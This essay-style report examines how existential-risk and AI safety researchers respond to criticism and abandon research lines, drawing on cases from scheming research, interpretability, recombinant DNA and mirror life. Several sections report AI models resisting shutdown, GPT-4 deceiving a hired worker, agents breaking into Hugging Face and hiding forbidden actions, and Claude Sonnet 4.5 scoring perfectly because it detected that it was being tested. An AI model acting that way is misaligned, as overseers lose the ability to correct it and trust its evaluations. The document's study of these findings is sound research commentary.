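- Utility: do the results help people to set priorities, and will others find them credible?

The doomsday argument did well on accessibility and very badly on everything else. Some people have used it to argue that humanity has less than a 2.5% chance of dying out in the next 5,100 years, while others have used it to argue that the chance is 20% in the next century.

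Methods based on data also produced huge disagreements. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic. Both used a simple model that multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it then escapes, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Two estimates will end up that far apart if they differ by a factor of about 3,200 in the same direction on each step, so it helps to compare the assumptions for each step before comparing the totals.

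The most important finding was that researchers in the field often cited badly made estimates when better ones existed. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Several authors cited an estimate of extinction risk from a 2006 working paper that had never been published in a journal and that Beard, Rowe and Fox could not find online.

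They concluded that no method is best for every purpose, but that researchers should use the Delphi method and similar techniques more often. Their grades were informal, and others might have graded the methods differently. When the paper reappeared in a 2024 anthology, an introductory note said that its recommendations continued to inform the field. Beard co-edited the anthology, and the note doesn't identify any estimate that researchers have stopped using. A student could test the claim in a few weeks by counting the papers since 2020 that still cite the estimates the audit found weak.

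### An outside view of AI safety's culture

Outsiders can question assumptions that an internal audit leaves unexamined. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied AI safety somewhat as an ethnographer would, describing how its members recruit newcomers and decide what to believe. They examined online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

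Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They give the example of an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the recommended books and forums, takes a job at an AI company, and then keeps up with the research through the same forums. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's ideas with them.

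Most academic fields recruit and train people much as AI safety does. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. They also chose four sites where effective altruists were prominent, which made them more likely to find a single community. Finally, explaining how a belief spreads is not evidence that the belief is false.

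The field has also changed since the period the study describes, when FTX money was paying for many new projects. Most recent AI safety papers at the main conferences have no identifiable link to the field's known organisations or funders, and many of their authors may never have used its forums or careers advisers. The study probably still describes the field's older core fairly well.

When someone posted the abstract on a forum popular with that core, the post drew three comments, mostly about how hard the abstract was to read. Members may have discussed the study elsewhere, but this was a poor response to a claim about how they form their beliefs.

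### A comparison with research on ape language

AI safety researchers use the word "scheming" for an AI system that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Several research teams reported signs of it in 2024 and 2025. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

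A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. But when he recorded Nim's sessions and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, begging for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results in 1979.

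Summerfield and colleagues made four criticisms of the research on scheming:

- It relies on anecdotes. In a well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.
- It often lacks proper controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. A model that simply follows instructions would do the same.
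- Its theory is unclear. If a model has orders both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, its hesitation looks sinister. But a model that has orders to recommend one dessert, and also learns that another is better, might hesitate in the same way.
- It describes models as if they were people. One report used the word "pretending" and its variants 137 times.

The comparison between ape language research and AI research is strongest on prompting. The trainers of the chimpanzee Nim gave away the sign they wanted, and some AI researchers have written scenarios that leave a model few options except blackmail. Both groups also cared deeply about the answer, which makes it easy for researchers to see what they hope or fear.

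The comparison works less well in other respects. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI abilities grow quickly, so a result that is weak today may hold for next year's model. AI experiments are also much easier to repeat. Anyone with access to a model can run the same prompt a thousand times, then change one word and run it again. Nobody could do that with Nim, so mistakes in AI research should come to light sooner.

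Missing a real case of scheming could also do far more harm than overrating an ape's abilities did. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes should not affect how anyone judges the evidence. They are right, but the stakes should affect what people do. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. Researchers can say that the evidence for scheming is weak and still recommend the precaution.

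A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, but thought that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for measuring how often a model is inclined to misbehave, but a single failure is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher rejected the complaint about language because a model can play a character, and it makes sense to describe what that character believes and wants. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs.

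In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the point about conflicting instructions by repeating an experiment in which models had sabotaged a shutdown command to finish some maths problems. Once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting, which supports Summerfield and colleagues' explanation. Two months later, however, Palisade Research, the nonprofit that had devised the original test, reported that several newer models still sometimes interfered after explicit instructions not to, at rates that depended heavily on the wording. Conflicting instructions therefore explain some of the behaviour, but possibly not all of it.

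The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face differed from the studies in the critique because nobody had written a story inviting OpenAI's agents to attack another company. It is much stronger evidence that AI agents can do serious harm without being told to. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI's agents were scheming, because an agent can break rules to complete a task without hiding a goal of its own. Critics of ape research turned out to be right about most of its claims, but AI safety researchers can't assume that critics of their field will be right too.

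### Paying for criticism

A field can also pay people to find its mistakes. In June 2022, organisers on the Effective Altruism Forum offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement's ideas and work. They received 341 entries and eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. That averages about $350 per entry, so the contest probably attracted more people who already wanted to write than people who needed the money.

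The top prizes went to technical critiques. Alex Bates reviewed the model that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare charities. Jennifer Lin examined an influential forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, which Open Philanthropy had based partly on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. Both critics accepted the general aim of the work they examined and showed where it fell short. These awards fit the complaint that effective altruists prefer criticism that leaves their basic assumptions alone. But the judges also rewarded a harsh review of the movement's community-building programmes.

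The contest's effects are hard to trace. GiveWell opened its own paid contest in September 2022, before the judges had announced the winners of this one, so the prizes can't have caused it, although the entries might have encouraged it. There seems to be no public record of how each criticised organisation responded.

One pseudonymous entry, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, warned about the movement's ties to Sam Bankman-Fried about two months before his exchange, FTX, collapsed. The contest's rules did not require anyone to consider the warning and explain in public why they would or wouldn't act on it. The entry didn't predict the fraud at FTX, though, and a good reply might not have prevented any of the damage.

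### Asking opponents to work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute wanted to know why participants in its 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed so strongly about AI.

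It recruited 11 "concerned" people, all experts in relevant subjects, and 11 "sceptics". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Participants read background material, debated online and by video, and made forecasts. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their minds.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
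|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their forecasts. But the forecasts also show that the groups agreed on much more than these ratios suggest. Both expected very powerful AI this century, and they mainly disagreed about how quickly it would become dangerous and how well society would respond.

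To score a possible crux, the institute asked how much each person's forecast would change with the answer. In the institute's worked example, Eve gives catastrophe a 3% chance and would still say 3% after a deadly cyberattack, so the cyberattack question is useless as a crux for her. Suppose instead that someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance thinks there is a 40% chance that evaluators will find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that finding would raise their forecast to 34%, its absence must lower the forecast to 19% (0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 19 = 25), so either answer would be informative.

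That question was among the best the participants found, but the institute expected even one of the top cruxes to reduce a typical 22.7-point disagreement by only about 1.2 points. It pointed out that people who knew of a question likely to bring them together would probably already disagree less.

The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding and lack of effort weren't to blame for the disagreement, since participants could summarise the other side's case well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics also put in more time, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the concerned group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had suggested some of the concerned participants.

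Another reader said that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with such good forecasting records. But according to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that the tournament's superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI achievements that then happened. The experts had underestimated progress too. This doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, but it is a reason to give their record less weight on this subject.

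The team published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. Other researchers are trying to make such projects easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help scientists on opposing sides of a dispute about how much members of minority groups stand out to observers.

The most useful next step for AI risk would be to question the same 22 people again. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views more than theory would. The Hugging Face break-in may not meet any of their cruxes exactly, but it is close enough that their current forecasts would be interesting.

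### Accept, reject with reasons, or test

In five of the six cases, people could ignore even a good objection without explaining why. A panel can prevent this by asking a named person to give each criticism one of three written answers by a fixed date:

- Accept it, and state what will change, who will change it and by when.
- Reject it with reasons, identify the step that is wrong, and say what evidence would change the answer.
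- Test it, and agree with the critic beforehand on the method, the budget and which result would support each side.

The panel should first divide a wide-ranging critique into separate claims. Otherwise the field can reject the weakest claim and treat the whole critique as answered. The table shows some of the criticisms above divided in this way.

| Claim | Answer | What the reply could contain |
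|---|---|---|
| Researchers cite an estimate that readers can't find | Accept | Course organisers remove it from their reading lists within a month |
| Bostrom wants worldwide surveillance now | Reject with reasons | He proposed it for a world in which his hypothesis is true |
| His article could encourage such surveillance anyway | Accept | Teachers who assign it add a reading on how governments have abused emergency powers |
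| Models resist shutdown only because their instructions conflict | Test | Researchers repeat the experiment with clear priorities and a harmless cover story |
| Extinction matters mainly because of the harm to people alive at the time | Accept or reject with reasons | A funder says which view guides its grants, since no experiment can settle the matter |

The person who replies to a criticism should know the work but should not be its author, who has the most to lose by accepting the criticism. The critic should then be able to publish a short response next to the reply. If the critic has good reason to fear losing a job or grant, the panel can pass on the criticism without naming the critic.

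Answering every criticism may take too much time. If a careful reply takes four hours, replying to all 341 contest entries would have taken about 1,360 hours, compared with 124 for the 31 winners. A panel could answer the criticisms most likely to change a decision, plus a small random sample of the rest, so that the judges' tastes don't entirely determine which criticisms get a reply.

"Test" is the easiest answer to abuse, because promising a study takes no effort. If nobody has provided a budget and a start date within three months, the panel should publicly list the criticism as unanswered.

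## Changing course or stopping a line of research

A field can accept a criticism in writing and then carry on as before. People who stop a line of research lose their grants, their students' projects and the use of skills they spent years building, so they need a strong reason to stop. Biologists, AI researchers and mathematicians have all faced this problem, with different results.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

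In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the product recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 researchers at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and Berg later led its committee.

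In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody had shown that either was harmful, and the signers had no authority over other laboratories, yet researchers seem to have kept to the pause. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments and that some signers wanted to do them themselves. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so nobody had to stop indefinitely.

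About 140 people attended that meeting in February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that provisional advice would become rigid law. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. It began to relax them within three years, as the work turned out to be safer than many had feared.

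The organisers of the 1975 meeting had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, and most of the participants were biologists with an interest in resuming the work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in under four days, but it didn't satisfy people who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents heard evidence. The board let the research proceed with some extra safeguards, which suggests that including outsiders would not have prevented the 1975 agreement.

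About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms designed for release into the environment, and social scientists and ethicists took part alongside biologists. They produced separate appeals on different subjects. The broader agenda answered the old complaint about scope, but the 1975 participants had the simpler job of deciding whether particular experiments could restart and on what conditions.

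### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was among the researchers working towards a mirror cell. In December 2024 she and 37 co-authors, including immunologists and ecologists, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning against creating such a cell. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. The authors concluded that such an organism could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

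Adamala gave up the work. The group asked other researchers not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for them, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would not be severely dangerous. As in 1974, some of the people asking for restraint stood to lose from it. They also had time, since they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and nobody yet had a product or company to protect.

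Participants at later meetings, including ones in Paris and Manchester in 2025, found it harder to agree on where to set the limits. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Chemists can already make short ones. A mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins, could make longer ones more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China works on mirror versions of biological machinery, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror molecules.

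The disagreement depends largely on how much work would remain once someone had made a mirror ribosome. If the remaining steps would take decades, banning the ribosome would give up possible medicines for little extra safety. If they would take two years, a limit only on the finished cell would leave little time to stop anyone who ignored it. A panel could ask for separate estimates of each remaining step, and funders could require projects to pass a review, or stage gate, before making the ribosome, as some geoengineering projects have done before outdoor tests.

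### Google DeepMind's change of emphasis

Researchers can also stop work because it is producing too little. By 2025 mechanistic interpretability was one of the largest topics in AI safety, and many people in it hoped to reverse-engineer a neural network completely. On 1 December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up that goal. They would instead work on specific safety problems and judge any method by whether it helped.

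Their main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept that a person can recognise. For months the team tried to reduce the error in this rewriting. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that week, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, because nobody could tell from a lower error what the tool was good for.

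The team then tried "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly.

- It had predicted that detectors built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data. For the most part they did not.
- Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge.
- They did well when researchers did not know what to look for, for example in finding a hidden goal that someone had trained into a model.

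The team kept the tool for that last purpose but cut back its research on it, because it judged that the results did not justify how much effort the whole field was putting into it.

It also cited an example from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had scored perfectly on the company's tests for misbehaviour because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda and colleagues say the subtraction itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour, though they doubt it.

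These results are good evidence against relying so heavily on one tool, but weaker evidence against the original goal. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that other tools might reach it. They decided on the change themselves and deny that Google pressed them to be useful. They report that the team still disagrees about how much curiosity-driven work to keep.

One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a field that funds only work with a visible payoff will miss its biggest discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, but think interpretability researchers already do too much open-ended work because they enjoy it. Another reader, a long-standing sceptic, thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years and blamed a culture of "genius worship". If the outcome was foreseeable, the field would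 have saved a lot of effort by agreeing in 2021 or 2022 on what failure would look like.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that using simpler methods is like fixing software by changing settings until it works. Nobody can tell when the fix will stop working because nobody knows why it works, and future AI may differ greatly from today's. Someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of predicting a failure.

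Gao also offers evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a "circuit", a set of connected parts, that included more than two dozen attention heads with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team used small models trained from scratch to be easy to understand, and explaining these is easier than explaining a model that people already use. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao knows of.

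A commenter said that fully understanding a model is impossible, because being certain about one behaviour requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that there may be no description of a terabyte-sized model that is both detailed enough to be accurate and short enough to grasp. The commenter and the DeepMind team still wanted some people to work on interpretability, so the practical dispute is about how many people should do so.

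### Anthropic's change, and evidence that points the other way

Anthropic held on to the ambitious goal for longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared it to building an MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought recent breakthroughs gave it a real chance of success. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's interpretability team now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

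Lindsey gives several reasons. The most urgent is that reading what a model writes while it reasons may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs people who can investigate why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved hard to produce.

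The team also had a promising alternative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must carry much of the same information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers checking the model used the method to find cases in which its internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

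Urgency is a good reason to move staff, but it doesn't affect whether the older goal is achievable. Two months before Lindsey's update, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had lost confidence in that goal partly by mistake. He had helped produce the original evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition model that seemed to spread the concept of a car across neurons for dogs. They and others concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers would have to untangle a network before they could read it. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to do this. Cammarata now thinks he misread the circuit, and he knows of no other published example.

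When Cammarata retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none. In Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses he audited have one main job. The exceptions are often related. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though with different tools and models.

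Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and other researchers have doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both estimates could be right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of them combine to produce an answer. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

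Research from Anthropic's own fellowship programme offers partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) agree that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. Adjusting individual neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore useful tools, but the results don't bring a complete explanation of the model much closer.

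Commercial interest could also revive the older goal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks give Goodfire a financial stake in the hypothesis, so a test by people outside both companies would be more useful than further results from either.

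### Declarations without power

In the cases so far, the people who called for a change could make it themselves or persuade funders to support it. Mathematicians could do neither in 2026. On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it.

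Less than four weeks later, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported. There is no sign that the statement slowed the companies down, though they might have published more without it. They gain publicity from each famous problem they solve and lose little if mathematicians disapprove.

The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians signed, reserves authorship credit for humans. Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI nonetheless signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Signatories can follow the declaration in their own papers, and editors among them can apply it in their journals, but a company can bypass those journals by publishing on its own website.

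A company like OpenAI does need experts to vouch for its results. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that a theory related to the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, but said the company had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Mathematicians could go further by agreeing to check a company's proofs only if it first credits the human work they build on. This would be easier to enforce than a general appeal for restraint, although a company could look for less demanding reviewers or rely on computer-checked proofs.

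### Agreeing on the terms before the results arrive

People who have spent years on a programme can nearly always find a reason to continue, so they should agree on what would count against it before they see the results. For a programme that may be unproductive, a good test is whether its method does better than the alternative that needs the fewest resources. Suppose a team compares the two on 20 new tasks, and that a useless method has a 50% chance of winning each task while a good one has a 75% chance. If the tasks are independent, the chance that the programme continues depends on how many wins the team requires.

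| Wins needed to continue | Chance that a useless method continues | Chance that a good method continues |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 13% | 90% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 79% |
| 15 of 20 | 2% | 62% |

A strict rule saves money but ends more good programmes. If people's careers depend on the programme and the next stage is cheap, 13 wins may be the better choice.

Extensions weaken any such rule. If a useless method gets a second try on new tasks after falling short of 13 wins, its chance of passing at least once rises from 13% to about 25%. With five tries, it is about 51%. Nanda and colleagues aim to know within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. They recommend at most one extension, with its own deadline, and suggest discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

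Two weeks is too short for some kinds of science, so a funder could set aside a fixed share of its budget for slower work and judge that work by a separate criterion. For research that aims at full understanding, a criterion based on Gao's argument could be that at least one method scores above zero, by a chosen date, on the strict tests that all methods now fail.

The tests can also go wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision* tells researchers to keep checking that a proxy task still tracks the real goal, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of it, asks when, how and by whom this should be done. At the start, a panel should name someone from outside the programme to do the checking. It should also name whoever will make the final decision, normally the person who controls the budget. If the work could endanger the public, people outside the field should share in that decision, as the residents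 of Cambridge did.

For dangerous research, the panel should state what evidence would allow work to resume, as the mirror life group did. It should also say how researchers could gather that evidence without creating the hazard itself. For example, experiments on mirror molecules can test how immune systems respond without building a mirror cell.

Researchers will be more candid about poor results if they don't expect to lose their jobs over them. DeepMind's interpretability team kept its staff and applied their skills to other problems, which must have made the change easier to propose. A funder can offer similar security by promising staff six months' pay if their programme closes. For eight people who earn £80,000 a year, this costs £320,000, the same as running the programme for another six months, so the promise pays for itself if it leads the team to admit failure six months sooner.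 Students also need time to finish their degrees, and everyone should be able to publish the negative results under their own names.

The panel should set a date to review its decision. Lindsey's 18-month horizon ends in June 2028, when Anthropic could compare the new work's results with what its researchers expected. The panel should also list the main evidence behind its decision, and reconsider early if any of that evidence proves unreliable. If interpretability researchers had kept such a list, the 2019 car circuit would have been on it, and someone might have tried to find a second example before 2026.

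## Making review a regular part of the field

Setting a date to revisit a decision is useful only if someone is still responsible for the review after the panel disbands. Funders and universities have tried several permanent arrangements for scrutinising research, and existential risk researchers have proposed others.

| Arrangement | Cost | Changes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics programme (Human Genome Project) | 3–5% of the project's budget | Studies and advice on privacy and genetic discrimination, but critics saw little effect on the science |
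| Social scientists inside laboratories | About 12 weeks of one person's time per study | Mostly small changes in laboratory practice, in 20 of 30 studies |
| Stage gate for a geoengineering test | About £131,000 in related grants, plus unpaid effort | A delay, during which the researchers cancelled the test |
| New conferences, a journal or assessment reports | No published estimate | None yet, because they are proposals |
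| Asking an older field about its mistakes | A few hours | None yet |

### A separate ethics programme

The US government began the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. The National Institutes of Health set aside 5% of its genome project budget, and the Department of Energy 3%, for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. Scholars used the money to study questions such as whether an insurer could refuse to cover someone because of a genetic test. The protected budget let them work for years without asking biologists for money.

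Critics usually complain that this programme ran alongside the science without guiding it. Stavrianakis's *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* describes how later critics called it "downstream" and "external". Its researchers could give advice and point out problems, but they did not take part in the scientific work.

That matters less if the danger lies outside the laboratory. However much biologists thought about insurers misusing test results, they could not have prevented it without Congress, which in 2008 banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Researchers in the programme had been studying the problem since the early 1990s, but campaigners also pushed for the law, so it is hard to say how much the programme contributed.

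A field that wants to examine its own goals and norms needs a form of review that is closer to its daily decisions and probably uses fewer resources. At 5%, a field of 1,000 people would have 50 of them working full time on its ethics.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University tried to get closer to those decisions. His Socio-Technical Integration Research project placed social scientists and philosophers in laboratories, ideally for 12 weeks each. They met the researchers regularly and went through a one-page sheet with four boxes:

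- Opportunity: what decision does the researcher face?
- Considerations: what should influence it?
- Alternatives: what else could the researcher do?
- Outcomes: what did the researcher choose?

Fisher trained his team with an example from his earlier work. A doctoral student told him that an experimental material was "messy". The head of the laboratory had specified that material, so the student had not treated it as a choice. Fisher and the student spent several weeks discussing what mattered about the material and what could replace it. The student then switched to a material that worked better and was less harmful to the environment. The switch also opened a new line of research for the laboratory.

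Fisher's final report, available on the research grant database Grantome, covers 30 such studies in 13 countries. It gives the results as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers.

| Use of the sheet | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

This striking pattern doesn't prove that the sheet caused the changes. The social scientists chose how often to use it, and they could use it often only where laboratory staff cooperated. Those staff may also have been readier to change. People also recorded decisions on the sheet, so those who didn't use it may have missed small changes. A fairer test would be to choose at random which laboratories take part first and have someone else record changes in all of them.

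*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011), an annual report on the project, gives examples of what changed. Several people in one laboratory went back to wearing lab coats after a visiting philosopher asked about safety. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. In another laboratory, a researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous. The group couldn't settle the question, and the researcher said the discussion may have been a "waste of time". A year and a half after one study, the head of the laboratory said that some changes had lasted and others had not. The changes that lasted fitted what the student already wanted from the research.

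These improvements were worthwhile, but none concerned whether the laboratory should be doing the research at all. Stavrianakis, who took part in the project, thinks the project's design explains why. He used the sheet more than a hundred times in a laboratory in Basel, where one biologist was developing a cheaper way to make an antibiotic for drug-resistant infections. Few drug companies were investing in antibiotics. When the two men reached "alternatives", the biologist suggested cosmetics companies, because the drug also treats acne. Stavrianakis gave him a copy of the completed sheet, hoping it would prompt further thought. About a week later, the biologist said a large drug company had hired him.

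Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley who had worked with Stavrianakis, set a harder test. He thought a collaboration was worthwhile only if it let the two sides identify a problem or do something that neither could have before. He tried to achieve this at SynBERC, a synthetic biology centre that the National Science Foundation funded from 2006. He wanted anthropologists to help decide what the research was for, while the biologists mostly expected practical help with safety and public acceptance. Rabinow lost his role as head of this work and later left the centre.

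Fisher got small changes from scientists by asking little of them. Rabinow asked for a say in the purpose of the research, but he had no control over its budget and could not make the biologists respond. A field could use Fisher's sheet for everyday decisions and take questions of purpose to funders and heads of centres, who can act on the answers. It should also agree in writing on the visitor's role, since the two sides at SynBERC understood it differently.

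The method takes little of a scientist's time. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a more recent study, planned an interview, 12 weekly sessions with the sheet and a final interview. If each takes an hour, a participant spends about two working days in total. The visitor's 12 weeks make up nearly all of the time the method requires.

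### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

A funder can stop an experiment. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework for "responsible innovation", which they had developed partly while advising a funder about an experiment in SPICE, a British project on cooling the planet by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The SPICE team wanted to float a balloon one kilometre up, tethered by a hose, and pump water through the hose. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* puts the amount at a few dozen litres, which would have evaporated before reaching the ground.

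One of the framework's four dimensions is reflexivity, which here means researchers examining their own work rather than a whole field examining itself.

| Dimension | What researchers should do | What happened in SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Consider what the work could lead to, including effects that nobody intends | A review panel asked for more on the risks and uncertainties of cooling the planet this way |
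| Reflexivity | Examine their own purposes, assumptions and interests | The scientists had to explain the purpose of the test, and the team later discussed a patent application that named two of its members |
| Inclusion | Listen to the public and to people with a stake in the work | Researchers held small public discussions, then interviewed 29 people and ran a workshop for 15 |
| Responsiveness | Change course in the light of the answers | The funders postponed the test, and the team then cancelled it |

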